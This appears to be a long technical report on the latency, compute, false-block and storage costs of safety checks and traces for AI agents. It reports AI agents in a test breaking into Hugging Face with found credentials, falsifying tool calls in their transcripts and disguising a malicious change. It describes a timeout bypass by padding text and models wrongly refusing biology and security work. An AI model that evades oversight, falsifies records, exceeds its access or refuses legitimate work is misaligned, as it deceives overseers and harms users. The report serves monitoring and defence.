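In *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026), the guard sends its objections back to the agent, which revises its plan. This raised the average time per step by 5.1 seconds, from 1.9 to 7.0, which would add 102 seconds over 20 steps. The added time includes the agent's revisions, so a faster guard would remove only part of it.

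Doing the slow part of a check in advance can reduce the delay. *VIGIL* (2026) uses a language model to turn an agent's written instructions into formal rules, and ordinary software then checks the agent's behaviour against them. The whole process took 4.38 seconds, and 92.5% of that was the one model call that compiles the rules. An operator can store the rules and reuse them, which leaves only the check itself, at 0.27 seconds.

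The operator can also reserve the slow check for uncertain cases. In Agent-Sentry's tests, the average run had two actions, and using a model to judge every action would have added 2.4 seconds per run. Fast rules and a small classifier settled all but 3.1% of the decisions, which kept the average delay to 0.073 seconds.

Some checks can also run at the same time as the action they check. While the agent looks up an order in the retailer's own database, the guard can check the request, and the software can withhold the result until the check passes. This works only if the action changes nothing and sends nothing outside the company, so a refund must still wait for the check.

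### Why checks in series lengthen the slowest runs

Although the average added delay is 0.073 seconds, each action that goes to the judge waits 1.2 seconds. If the waits are independent, about 6% of runs with two actions include at least one such wait, so the p95 of the added delay is about 1.2 seconds, 16 times the average. With the retailer's 20 actions, 47% of runs would include at least one.

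Checks that are usually fast have the same problem. The text classifier in *Reflex-Guard* (2026) took a median of 41 milliseconds, but one check in a hundred took more than 326 milliseconds. If the retailer's agent waited for 20 of these checks and slow checks occurred independently, 18% of runs (1 − 0.99²⁰) would include at least one slow check.

A run's total checking time also depends on whether slow checks tend to occur in the same run. The judge in *Parallax* took a median of 2.1 seconds per check, with a p95 of 3.4. If slow checks occurred at random, fast ones would partly offset them, and 95% of runs with 20 checks would spend less than roughly 50 seconds on checking. If an overloaded server slowed every check in the same run, the p95 could approach 20 × 3.4 = 68 seconds. Multiplying the median by 20 gives 42 seconds whether or not slow checks cluster. An operator should record each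 run's total checking time and calculate the p95 from those totals.

If several checks apply to the same action, the software can run them in parallel, so the agent waits only for the slowest one instead of for each in turn. But each added check makes it more likely that at least one will be slow, so running them in parallel shortens typical waits more reliably than the longest ones.

### What to do when a check times out

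Each check needs a time limit, or one stalled check could hold up a run indefinitely. If a check doesn't finish in time, the software can stop the action (failing closed) or let it continue (failing open).

If the retailer used a check with Reflex-Guard's delays and set the limit at 326 milliseconds, about 1% of checks would time out, or 2,000 of the 200,000 actions a day. If the software let those actions continue, they would run unchecked. If it stopped them, it would interrupt about 1,800 of the 10,000 daily runs, nearly all of them harmless.

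A second attempt removes most of these cases. If the two attempts were independent, only about 20 actions a day would time out twice. But when the guard is overloaded, the second attempt will probably fail too, and the retries add to the load. A longer time limit for important actions also helps, since a customer would rather wait two more seconds for a refund than have the software refuse it.

In the tests reported in *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation*, the longest delays usually came with long texts. If the software lets actions continue after a timeout, an attacker could get past the guard by adding thousands of irrelevant words to a message. After a timeout, the software should therefore stop any action that could do lasting harm, as Claude Code does when its classifier returns no verdict.

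When the retailer can easily undo an action, stopping may do more damage than continuing. If the guard times out on a note in a customer's file, the software can fall back on pattern rules, which need no model, then let the note through and queue it for a later check. If the guard times out on a streamed answer, the software can stop releasing text and offer to connect the customer to a member of staff. If the guard fails completely, the agent could keep looking up orders while refunds and messages wait.

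## What output checks cost in computing and wrongly blocked answers

An operator can hide the delay by running the check while the agent does something else, but the check still uses processor time. Suppose the invented retailer runs a guard model that takes 0.6 seconds on each of its agent's 200,000 daily actions. If the processor handles one check at a time, the checks take about 33 hours of processor time a day.

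Checking an answer sentence by sentence can reduce delay but increase computing. Suppose the retailer's 160-token answer has 16 sentences of ten tokens each. A guard that checks only the finished answer processes 160 tokens. A guard that rechecks all the text so far after every sentence processes 1,360, unless its software stores the earlier calculations.

Checks also stop some harmless answers. That cost falls on the people who asked, and it doesn't appear on the operator's computing bill.

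### The cost of a cascade

For a cascade such as auto mode's two-stage classifier, the average cost per item is

cost = c₁ + e × c₂

where c₁ is the cost of the first check, c₂ the cost of the second, and e the share of items escalated. If the first check costs 0.5 units, the second costs 10, and 5% of items go on to the second, the average is 0.5 + 0.05 × 10 = 1 unit. Running the expensive check on everything would cost ten times as much.

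*The Alignment Tax* (2026) extends the formula to any number of stages by multiplying each stage's cost by the share of items that reach it. The total can never exceed the cost of running every check on every item, but it can exceed the cost of running only the last check on every item. A two-stage cascade therefore saves money only if c₁ is less than (1 − e) × c₂.

In *StepShield* (2026), free pattern rules settled 74.2% of an agent's steps, and a language model judged the rest at $0.0003 a step. For the retailer's 200,000 actions, that would cost about $15 a day, compared with $60 if the model judged every action. The share of steps sent to the model rose only from 25.1% to 26.9% when the share of bad runs rose from 1% to 20%, because most of those steps were harmless but looked complicated. An operator can therefore estimate the cost of a cascade from ordinary traffic, without knowing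 how common attacks are.

A cascade can also add computing time without improving its results. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) audited a defence against instructions that attackers plant in the material an agent reads. The early layers took about 12 milliseconds per request, but they sent 33% of requests to a language model, and those requests took 2.5 seconds. The average was therefore about 0.83 seconds, and throughput fell from 83.6 requests a second to 1.2. The model's verdicts did not change which requests the system flagged, because a rule in the software discarded all 90 that would have made a difference. Following those 90 verdicts would have removed 57 false alarms and added 33 missed attacks.

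### Constitutional Classifiers++

The most detailed figures on a cascade in commercial use come from Anthropic. Its Constitutional Classifiers are meant to stop Claude from helping anyone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They must withstand jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get past a model's safeguards. Anthropic trains the classifiers on examples that a language model writes from a list of permitted and forbidden topics.

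*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) described the first generation, which used one guard for the user's messages and another for the model's answers. The guards raised the share of test jailbreaks that the system refused from 14% to over 95%. They also added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model and raised refusals on production traffic by 0.38 percentage points.

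In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the two guards with a single "exchange classifier" that reads the answer together with the conversation, because an answer can look harmless on its own but be dangerous as a reply to a particular question. The new classifier halved the rate at which testers found serious weaknesses, but it took 50% more computing than the two old guards together.

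The researchers then put a smaller classifier in front, which escalated about 10% of traffic to the second stage. Total computation fell 5.4-fold. Roughly a threefold reduction came from a more efficient second-stage classifier, so the cascade itself cut computation by less than half. The small classifier still had to process all traffic and accounted for 77% of the remaining computation.

The final version uses a linear probe instead. Each layer of a language model turns every token into a long list of numbers, called activations. The probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights and adds up the results to get a score for harm. The main model has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe adds very little work. For one 27-billion-parameter model, the researchers estimate that the probe takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate guard.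 The probe averages its scores over recent tokens so that one odd word doesn't trigger it.

When the probe's score passes a threshold, a guard model built from Claude Haiku 4.5 examines the exchange. The final score is a weighted average, 55% from the probe and 45% from the guard. Averaging helps because the two tend to make different mistakes. The probe was almost as good as the guard at stopping jailbreaks, but it flagged more harmless scientific questions. These false flags matter less in a first stage, where a flag sends the exchange to the guard instead of causing a refusal.

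| System | Computing cost (first generation = 100) | Serious weaknesses found per 1,000 attempts | Production requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| First generation, rebuilt for comparison | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier alone | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Cascade without a probe | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The cascade formula reproduces the last two compute figures. In the table's units, the small classifier used about 21.4 per exchange, and the second stage used about 64 for each exchange that reached it. The small classifier escalated 10% of exchanges, so the total was 21.4 + 0.10 × 64 = 27.8. The probe that replaced it used almost no compute and escalated 5.5%, so the total fell to 0.055 × 64 ≈ 3.5.

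The cascade with a probe reduces computing overhead 8-fold compared with the cascade without one, 29-fold compared with the first-generation classifiers, and about 40-fold compared with the exchange classifier, which uses the most computing of these designs. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports an overhead of about 1% of the computing for Claude Opus 4 traffic. This is consistent with the other figures, since the first generation's overhead was 23.7%, and 3.5% of that is 0.8%.

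Anthropic also paid outsiders to attack the system, which is called red-teaming. They spent an estimated 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts and found one serious weakness, defined as an attack that gets detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. No attack worked on all eight. One case is too few to rank the designs, because the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.028 per thousand attempts, which is above the rate for the first generation. Experts outside the programme also found jailbreaks that worked across questions against the cascade without a probe, so a good result from the programme does not rule out such attacks.

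The headline drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%, compares different models and periods, and the first figure is an increase in refusals rather than a total. On 10 million exchanges, the figures amount to 38,000 additional refusals and 5,000 total refusals. The first generation, as rebuilt for comparison, refused 0.073%, or 7,300 in 10 million, and the cascade without a probe refused 3,600. If those rates are comparable, the probe cut computation 8-fold but added about 1,400 refusals per 10 million exchanges.

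### Probes at Google, and who can use them

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) tested probes for detecting prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks. The work was done at Google DeepMind and informed the probes Google now uses in Gemini. Running a probe took less than a ten-thousandth of the computing needed to have a language model judge the prompt.

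| Classifier | Ordinary prompts wrongly flagged | Harmless security questions wrongly flagged | Short attack requests missed | Disguised attack requests missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.7% | 6.7% | 8.6% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.7% | 25.5% | 11.4% | 41.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 14.1% | 8.6% | 20.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 6.7% | 16.0% | 33.9% |

The probe did about as well as the language models on simple requests but missed twice as many disguised ones as Flash did. Kramár and colleagues combined the two in a cascade. The probe's result stands when its score is very low or very high, and Flash classifies the cases in between. When Flash handled 8% of prompts, the cascade made fewer errors than either did alone, though the margins of error were wide. Even a cascade that cost about a fiftieth as much as Flash did better than Flash alone. By the cascade formula,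 Flash would have handled about 2% of prompts in that case.

Which method makes fewer errors depends on how much weight each kind of error gets. Kramár and colleagues weighted a false alarm on an ordinary prompt ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because attacks are rare and there are many ordinary users. An operator more worried about attacks would set different thresholds and might send more prompts to Flash.

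Probes can also fail on text unlike their training data. A probe that averaged its scores over the whole prompt missed 99% of attack requests placed among hundreds of thousands of tokens of harmless code. One that used only the highest-scoring short passage missed 3%. Adding such long prompts to the training data also worked, but made training 22 times as expensive.

A probe needs the main model's activations, so a company that uses Claude or Gemini through an interface can't build one. The provider's probes may help, but they look for the provider's concerns, such as weapons, and not for a refund to the wrong customer. The retailer could put pattern rules or a small text classifier in front of a larger guard, or it could run a model with public weights and build a probe for that. A probe works only with the model it was trained on, so the retailer would have to train a new one if it switched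 models.

Companies that do run their own model can capture its activations. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) measured the delay and memory this adds on a 7-billion-parameter model. It added no measurable delay to a single request and 0.067% when the model handled eight at once. The captured data took 4 to 41 mebibytes of memory. These figures exclude the probe's own calculation, which is small if the probe is linear.

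Setting the threshold was harder. In one test, the researchers used 100 harmless cases to choose a threshold that should have kept the false alarm rate below 10%. On new cases, the rate was 18.7%. An operator should therefore measure the rate again after deployment.

### Why most blocked answers are harmless

Suppose one exchange in 100,000 is harmful, so 10 million exchanges include 100 harmful ones. A check that catches 95% of the harmful exchanges and wrongly blocks 0.05% of the rest stops 95 harmful exchanges and about 5,000 harmless ones. Only 1.9% of the exchanges it blocks are harmful, although it classifies 99.95% of all exchanges correctly.

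The general formula is

share of blocks that are correct = p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

where p is the share of exchanges that are harmful, d the share of those that the check catches, and f the share of harmless exchanges that it blocks. Better detection hardly changes the result, since catching all 100 harmful exchanges would raise the share of correct blocks only from 1.9% to 2.0%. Halving the false blocks would nearly double it. For half of the blocks to be correct, the check could wrongly block only about one harmless exchange in 105,000.

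If 1% of exchanges were harmful, the same check would be right in 95% of its blocks. A test set in which half the items are attacks therefore makes a check look far more precise than it will be in use. A single block is also poor evidence against the person who asked, so an operator that closed accounts after one block would mostly punish innocent customers.

Nobody knows the true share of harmful requests. Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* reports that Anthropic found about 35 research efforts with potentially concerning activity in 30 days, but could not tell whether the people involved meant harm. The count suggests that such cases are rare, but it can't be turned into a rate because one effort may involve many exchanges and Anthropic may have missed others.

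This is also why a cascade needs an accurate second stage. Anthropic's probe escalates 5.5% of traffic, or 550,000 of 10 million exchanges, and the system refuses about 5,000. If it refused every escalated exchange, it would refuse about 110 times as many.

### How to measure false blocks

The rate of wrongly blocked answers in a test depends heavily on the text used. *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) tested several guards on school mathematics, programming exercises and general questions. The guard model Llama Guard 3 flagged 0.07% of answers, and SingProbe, a guard built into the main model, flagged 0.04% or less. This material is plainly harmless, so these rates are weak evidence of how often the guards would wrongly flag answers in harder cases.

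*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) used harder prompts. With either a guard model or a probe in place, 26% of 100 harmless prompts went unanswered. With the guard model, 35% of 400 harmless prompts from the OR-Bench collection also went unanswered. The unguarded model refused 8% of the 100 prompts, so the guards caused only part of these refusals.

False blocks add up when any one of several checks can refuse a request. At least one of six safeguards from the same study, not counting the guard model, led to a refusal on 56% of the 100 prompts and 88% of the OR-Bench prompts. Auto mode's two stages and Anthropic's cascade avoid this because the later stage can allow what the earlier one flagged.

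A larger guard isn't necessarily more accurate, and two guards with nearly the same detection score can differ greatly in how much harmless content they flag. *Exstill* (2026) compared guards on 72,229 items in six languages. The study's own 4-billion-parameter guard scored higher on detecting harm than Llama Guard 4 (12 billion parameters) and gpt-oss-safeguard (20 billion). It came within one point of the best model, Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B, but flagged 9.8% of the harmless content in the false-alarm test, less than half that model's rate. Because the researchers were testing their own product, an operator should repeat the comparison on its own text.

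Small tests can't establish a low false-block rate. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026), several classifiers raised no false alarms on 125 harmless prompts, but their true rate could still be as high as 2.9%. At that rate, the retailer would wrongly block 290 of its 10,000 daily answers. *BACGUARD* (2026), a guard against unauthorised access to web services, blocked none of 1,732 harmless requests, so its true rate could be as high as 0.22%, or 22 answers a day. An operator needs about 6,000 harmless examples with no blocks to show that the rate is below 0.05%.

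The retailer produces that many answers in less than a day. It can run a new check on live traffic without letting it block anything, as Anthropic did with its cascade for a month, and have someone read the flagged answers. If the check flags 0.05% of answers, that person reads five a day. This measures false blocks with little reading, but finding bad answers the check misses still requires random sampling.

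### When false blocks hit professional work

Even when the average rate of wrongly blocked exchanges is low, the rate for a small group of users can be much higher. If 0.05% of all exchanges are wrongly blocked, and all of those are among the 1% of exchanges about biology, then 5% of biology exchanges are wrongly blocked.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, was an extreme case. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company intentionally launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, because it judged that the model could give real help to someone developing a biological weapon. Anthropic calls this approach a "safety margin", in which the classifier also blocks requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get past it. In Anthropic's apps, blocked requests went to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8.

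*Claude's Benchmark Problems* collects results from independent testers. In Artificial Analysis's tests, the weaker model took over from Fable 5 on about 8% of tasks. Fable 5 refused about 35% of the long tasks in Agents' Last Exam, and Vals AI reported refusals on nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.2% when the weaker model answered the refused questions and 55.6% when refusals counted as failures. On Vals AI's overall index, counting refusals as failures lowered the score only from 75.1% to 74.9%, so a customer who looked only at that index would hardly have noticed the refusals.

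Security staff had similar trouble. Valentina Palmiotti of IBM told SC Media that the model refused even to read a blog post if it touched on security. A practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief cited Anthropic's false-positive rate of roughly 5% but had seen legitimate security prompts blocked significantly more often in testing. Both can be true because the practitioner tested security prompts, while an average over all users mostly covers other subjects.

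Anthropic rewrote the classifier's list of permitted and forbidden topics, retrained the classifier, and reported in August that biology requests went to a weaker model about 85% less often. Everyday health questions now mostly get through, but requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design do not, so professional biologists still can't use the model for much of their research. Anthropic claims that Fable 5.1, released in September, has 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity, according to ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 'sets a new standard for coding'*. The company says the safeguards are still more likely to trigger than those of Claude Opus 5.

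The same company had reported a refusal rate of 0.05% a few months earlier, for a less capable model and a narrower range of topics. The false-block rate therefore depends on how much harmless work the company is willing to block for extra protection, as well as on the quality of the classifier. Blocking more harmless work is easier to defend when an answer the classifier misses could contribute to a biological weapon than when it would merely be rude.

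Sending a blocked request to a weaker model reduces the harm of a false block, but it also has drawbacks. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the conversation stays on the weaker model until the user switches back. The checks also cover files and search results, so material the user didn't write can trigger a switch. Anthropic bills for some requests that it blocks before the model answers, including those its biology classifiers stop, and charges separately for the weaker model's reply. Customers who build their own software on Claude must set up the fallback themselves, or a blocked request stops.

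Security and life-science organisations can apply for programmes that give verified users fewer restrictions. This reduces false blocks for the people most affected without loosening the check for everyone, but someone has to verify the applicants, and the classifier still blocks those who don't apply or are waiting for approval.

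## What to record and how much space it takes

The operator has to decide what to record in a trace before knowing what anyone will ask about the run. A programmer may want to find the step that failed, or a security team may need to reconstruct an incident. If a customer complains about a missing refund, staff need the trace of that particular run, and even a representative sample of other runs won't help.

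### Finding the step that failed

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, tested how much a diagnosis depends on the completeness of the trace. They collected 220 failed runs from three agent systems that answered research questions or repaired software. For each run, experts marked the component responsible and the decisive step, which is the earliest point at which failure became inevitable. If a later component was supposed to catch an error and didn't, the decisive step is the one where it failed to do so. The researchers then had language models look for the same component and step. These are the results for a model that could search through the trace:

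| Contents of the trace | Correct component | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 66% | 30% |
| Everything except the system's configuration and design | 57% | 23% |
| Everything except the inputs to each step | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |

Full traces raised the share of runs in which the model correctly named the decisive step from 17% to 30%. This is the 76% relative improvement that the paper reports, but the model was still wrong in most runs. The experts' first judgements of the step agreed only moderately, so some failures may have no obvious decisive step. A programmer who knows the system might do better than the automated diagnosis that the study tested.

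The configuration includes the agent's standing instructions and its list of tools. It is the same for every run of one software version, so the invented retailer could store it once and put the version number in each trace, which would take almost no space. In the study, leaving the configuration out lowered the share of steps found from 30% to 23%.

Inputs take up far more space than outputs. In the OpenAI example from the first section, only about 1% of the tokens were output. Dropping the inputs would save nearly all the space, but in Chen and colleagues' test the model found about a third fewer of the faulty steps without them. Much of the input is repetition, because the model receives the whole conversation so far at every step. An operator can remove this repetition without losing information.

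*AgentTrace* (AlSayyad, Huang and Pal, 2026) proposes a format for such records. It covers the agent's operations and their timing, the model's prompts, answers and reasoning, and calls to outside systems. Shared identifiers let a programmer match the model's output to database operations. AgentTrace stores many arguments and results as summaries, so a trace could be useless for investigating a complaint if the summary omits the order number. AlSayyad and colleagues describe the overhead as low, but they didn't measure the delay or the storage.

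### Reconstructing an incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) shows how much investigators can learn from traces, and how much work it takes. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had over 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning.

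The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them had used a shared message board, and about 700 joined the attack. The investigators could follow how the attack developed by matching messages to the agents that wrote and read them. One agent set up the board, another found working Hugging Face credentials on the internet, and a third ran its own code on the company's servers.

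The records also had faults that other operators could avoid. The transcripts didn't include times for individual actions, so METR estimated them and checked its method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. Most transcripts were missing some activity, partly because resetting an agent's container (the closed environment it runs in) erased recent history.

About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified tool calls. The agents had found a way to make the transcript show one command while the computer ran another. METR found only small, obvious tests of this but couldn't rule out subtler cases. A second log that the agent can't reach would expose such changes. The retailer, for example, could compare its agent's refund calls with the payment company's own records.

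Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so METR had AI agents do most of the reading. This used about $400,000 of computing, or roughly $300 per transcript, which OpenAI provided free. The agents made mistakes that people took a while to notice, such as leaving a large amount of data out of a draft chart. METR's chief scientist called the agents' analysis "very credulous", according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

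OpenAI decided which period the investigators could examine and which data they received. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wants the law to require companies to publish agent traces. Such a law would help outsiders only if companies had recorded enough.

### How far reasoning explains behaviour

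A log of actions would have shown the attack on Hugging Face but not the reason for it. The agents' reasoning indicated that they were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. They wrongly expected it to check their transcripts for how they had obtained their answers. Without the reasoning, an investigator might have assumed that the agents were trying to get the test's answers, and OpenAI might have protected those answers without addressing the cause.

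The agents also wrote openly in their reasoning about faking their transcripts, apparently because they didn't expect the scorer to read it. Operators can't count on this, especially if future models learn that someone reads their reasoning.

Sincere reasoning can also leave out what caused a decision, as Na's test of a reasoning guard suggested. An operator can test a stated reason by changing one part of the input and running the agent again. Suppose the retailer's agent refuses a refund and writes that the return period has expired. If it grants the refund when only the date is moved inside the period, that supports the stated reason. If it grants the refund when only the customer's name is changed, the name affected the decision even though the reasoning left it out. Each version needs several runs because a model's answers vary.

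This kind of test needs the full inputs and a safe copy of the tools. Chen and colleagues tried something similar by rerunning failed tasks from the suspected step, which raised the share of faulty steps found from 30% to 33%. Stored inputs are therefore probably more useful than stored reasoning for finding the causes of failures.

Reasoning can also mislead its readers. In one case METR examined, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious code change with an innocent description. The AI reader's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second AI reader thought the first might have exaggerated the problem, because the other agents on the message board had approved the change. For a similar reason, Anthropic removes the agent's prose from the input to auto mode's classifier. Human investigators could look at the actions before they read the agent's account of them.

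### Why stored data grows faster than the work

Developers usually build agents with a framework, a ready-made package that runs the agent's loop and saves its state. *The Hidden Footprint* (Yu, Gui and colleagues, 2026) introduced AgentFootprint, a benchmark that measures how much data frameworks leave on disk, and tested eight frameworks in 1,061 runs. In the main test, each agent used the same model and tools to answer five questions from ten documents totaling 600 KB.

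| Framework | Data kept per task | After removing duplicates | Can the conversation be rebuilt? | Growth exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 5.10 MB | 0.50 MB | Yes | 1.74 |
| AutoGen | 2.49 MB | 0.07 MB | Yes | 1.95 |
| InfiAgent | 2.12 MB | 0.36 MB | Yes | 1.15 |
| Agno | 1.15 MB | 0.06 MB | Yes | 0.98 |
| LlamaIndex | 0.93 MB | 0.09 MB | Yes | 1.88 |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | 0.33 MB | 0.07 MB | Yes | 0.73 |
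| CrewAI | 0.32 MB | 0.05 MB | No | 1.20 |
| SmolAgents | 0 | – | No | – |

LangGraph and CrewAI both answered every question correctly, but LangGraph stored 15.7 times as much data. CrewAI's data weren't enough to rebuild the conversation. OpenAI's framework is a fairer comparison, because its data were enough and took up about a fifteenth of the space LangGraph used. Yu and colleagues turned storage off in five frameworks and found no clear difference in accuracy, so an operator can't tell from an agent's performance that it is recording too little.

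Some of the differences come from how the agents behave, such as how often they reread a document. Yu and colleagues isolated the effect of storage by replaying the same run through seven frameworks. The stored data ranged from 1.03 to 6.86 times the amount of text the agent had read.

The growth exponent describes what happens as runs get longer. Suppose each step adds a message of size m. A framework that saves each message once stores mT after T steps. One that saves the whole history at every step stores

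m × (1 + 2 + … + T) = m × T(T + 1)/2

For the retailer's 20 actions, saving the whole history each time takes 10.5 times as much space as saving each action once. Doubling the run to 40 actions almost quadruples the total, from 210m to 820m.

If stored data grow in proportion to T^α, where T is the length of a run, doubling the length multiplies the data by 2^α, so the data double when α is 1 and quadruple when α is 2. Yu and colleagues estimated α by having agents read the same 2 KB file 25, 50, 100 and 200 times. AutoGen had the highest exponent, 1.95, which corresponds to a 3.9-fold increase per doubling. LangGraph had stored 323 MB after 200 readings, although the agent had read only 400 KB of text.

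The exponents are averages over this range and may not hold for longer runs. LangGraph's data grew about fivefold between 50 and 100 readings but only about twofold between 100 and 200.

Much of this growth is avoidable. Keeping only LangGraph's newest checkpoint (a saved copy of the agent's state) cut the data left after the main test from 5.10 MB to 0.31 MB, and the conversation could still be rebuilt. Older checkpoints may be needed to return a workflow to an earlier state, but Yu and colleagues didn't test this.

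Long-lived sessions increase storage further. Ten identical tasks left 95.2 MB of data when run in one continuing LangGraph session, compared with 5.8 MB in ten separate sessions. If the retailer used a framework like this, it should start a new session for each request instead of continuing one session per customer.

### Removing repeated content

Deduplication saves space without changing how the framework works. The software stores each distinct block of text once and puts a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the text, wherever the block appeared. Yu and colleagues did this for text longer than 1 KB and reduced storage by a factor of 4.8 for OpenAI's framework, which had little repetition, and 32.7 for AutoGen. All 310 files passed restoration checks, and every conversation that could be rebuilt before deduplication could still be rebuilt afterward.

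Deduplication that compares raw files may find almost no duplicates. In one LangGraph store, such a comparison measured an average of 1.01 copies of each piece of content, when the actual average was about 12. The database had split the text across small pages, and the file format had rewritten characters such as line breaks, so identical passages no longer matched. To find the copies, the software has to read the individual database records.

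Ordinary compression can save more space than deduplication. Yu and colleagues estimate that it would shrink LangGraph's data to about 0.04 MB per task, but someone would have to unpack the whole archive to read any of it. Compression therefore suits old traces that people rarely open. Deduplication keeps individual blocks readable, but it makes deletion harder because the operator can remove a block only when no other trace refers to it.

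### How much the retailer would store

Yu and colleagues also measured an agent in commercial use, built on InfiAgent, that prepares supply-chain quotes. Its operator reports about 56 GB of stored data from about 1,000 rounds of work, or 56 MB a round. If each of the retailer's 10,000 daily runs left that much, the retailer would store 560 GB a day and about 102 TB in six months. Deduplication at the benchmark's rates would reduce this to between 3 and 21 TB, or to about 18 TB at InfiAgent's own 5.8-fold rate.

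The researchers examined eight of the system's tasks directly and found a median of 715 KB per task. Total storage depends on the mean, which a few very large tasks can raise far above the median. Multiplying the median by 10,000 tasks a day gives an estimate of 7 GB a day, which is too low by a factor of about 78. One quoting task left 131 MB, including 2.6 MB of finished work, 79 MB of logs and other framework data, and a 42 MB uploaded spreadsheet.

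The 56 MB average is uncertain because it relies on the operator's totals and a round may not match one customer request. It is probably too high for the retailer, since the 131 MB task made 184 model calls and the retailer's agent takes only 20 actions a run. If each run took 5.10 MB, as LangGraph did in the main test, the retailer would store 51 GB a day. At 0.31 MB, LangGraph's figure when it kept only the newest checkpoint, the retailer would store 3.1 GB a day. The retailer can get a better estimate by dividing a typical week's growth in storage by the number of runs that week. Measuring only a handful of traces could miss the very large ones.

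### What the storage costs

Prices depend on the provider and the contract. As an illustration, assume that plain storage costs $0.02 per gigabyte per month and that a searchable logging service charges $0.50 for each gigabyte it receives. With a retention period of six months, the retailer would eventually pay:

| Data per run | Data held after six months | Plain storage, per month | Searchable service, per month |
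|---|---|---|---|
| 56 MB | 102 TB | $2,040 | $8,400 |
| 5.10 MB | 9.3 TB | $190 | $770 |
| 0.31 MB | 0.6 TB | $11 | $47 |

At these rates, even 102 TB in plain storage would probably cost less than one reviewer's wages. Deduplication at InfiAgent's rate would lower the $2,040 to about $350. Keeping the data for less time would also reduce the cost of plain storage, but not a fee that the logging service charges when data arrive.

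The retailer could send the logging service only a short entry for each action, with the order number and the location of the full trace in plain storage. At 1 KB per action, the entries would take up 6 GB a month and cost about $3. Staff could then find the trace for a complaint within seconds. Searching all traces for a phrase would be slower, because the software would have to read through the plain storage. METR's investigation depended on such a search, since OpenAI found most of the relevant transcripts by searching for the message board's address.

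Analyzing stored traces can cost far more than storing them. The computing for METR's six-day investigation cost as much as about 16 years of plain storage at $2,040 a month. Investigating most complaints requires only one trace, but an operator that expects to investigate large incidents should also budget for the analysis.

### Ways to record less

Starting from 560 GB a day, the retailer could reduce its storage in several ways:

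| What the retailer keeps | Data per day | What it can't explain later |
|---|---|---|
| A random 1% of runs | 5.6 GB | Almost any individual complaint |
| Only runs in which a check blocked an action | About 43 GB | Harm that the checks missed |
| All runs, with each distinct block stored once | About 97 GB | Nothing, as long as it keeps the blocks |
| Links to outside records instead of copies | Depends on the records | What the agent saw, if a record has changed |
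| Only the tool name, time, duration and status of each action | 0.2 GB | Why the agent acted, and often what it did |

Random sampling works for common problems. If a fault affects 10 of the retailer's 10,000 daily runs, a 1% sample will catch one example every ten days on average. Sampling is much less useful when a few runs matter most. If OpenAI had kept a random tenth of its transcripts, it would have had a one in a thousand chance of keeping all three from the agents that set up the message board, found the credentials and got code running at Hugging Face. The retailer should also sample whole runs, because a single step is hard to interpret without the ones before it.

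*Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (Siddharth, Garai and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that recommends and applies sampling methods for IT monitoring data. In tests with simulated tools, it chose the best method in five of the nine cases where it applied one. The agent is designed to ask the user before it changes what the system keeps, which is sensible because nobody can recover a discarded trace.

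At auto mode's false-block rate, about 8% of the retailer's runs would contain a blocked action. Keeping only these flagged runs would take the 43 GB if they are of average size. But the classifier also misses some overreaching actions, and the retailer would lose the traces of those runs unless another check flagged them. It would need those traces to improve the classifier. It could keep every trace until most complaints have arrived, then discard the unflagged ones. Keeping a small random sample of unflagged runs would also show what normal behaviour looks like.

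Links to outside records are riskier than links to blocks in the trace store. If the trace only points to order 123 in the retailer's database, an investigator will see the order as it is now, and the address may have changed since the agent read it. A stored hash of the original record can prove that the record changed but can't recover the old address. The trace should contain a copy of any record the agent relied on, unless the database keeps every earlier version.

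Recording only names, times and status codes is enough to calculate delays and count failures, and it keeps most personal data out of the trace. But an entry that the agent called "cancel_order" at 14:02 doesn't show which order it cancelled or whether the customer asked for that. Chen and colleagues' model found the faulty step in only 17% of runs when given only the outputs, and it would probably do worse without them. Adding the arguments of each call, such as the order number or refund amount, would usually take less than a kilobyte per action and would at least let the retailer tell a customer what the agent did.

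## What stored traces can expose

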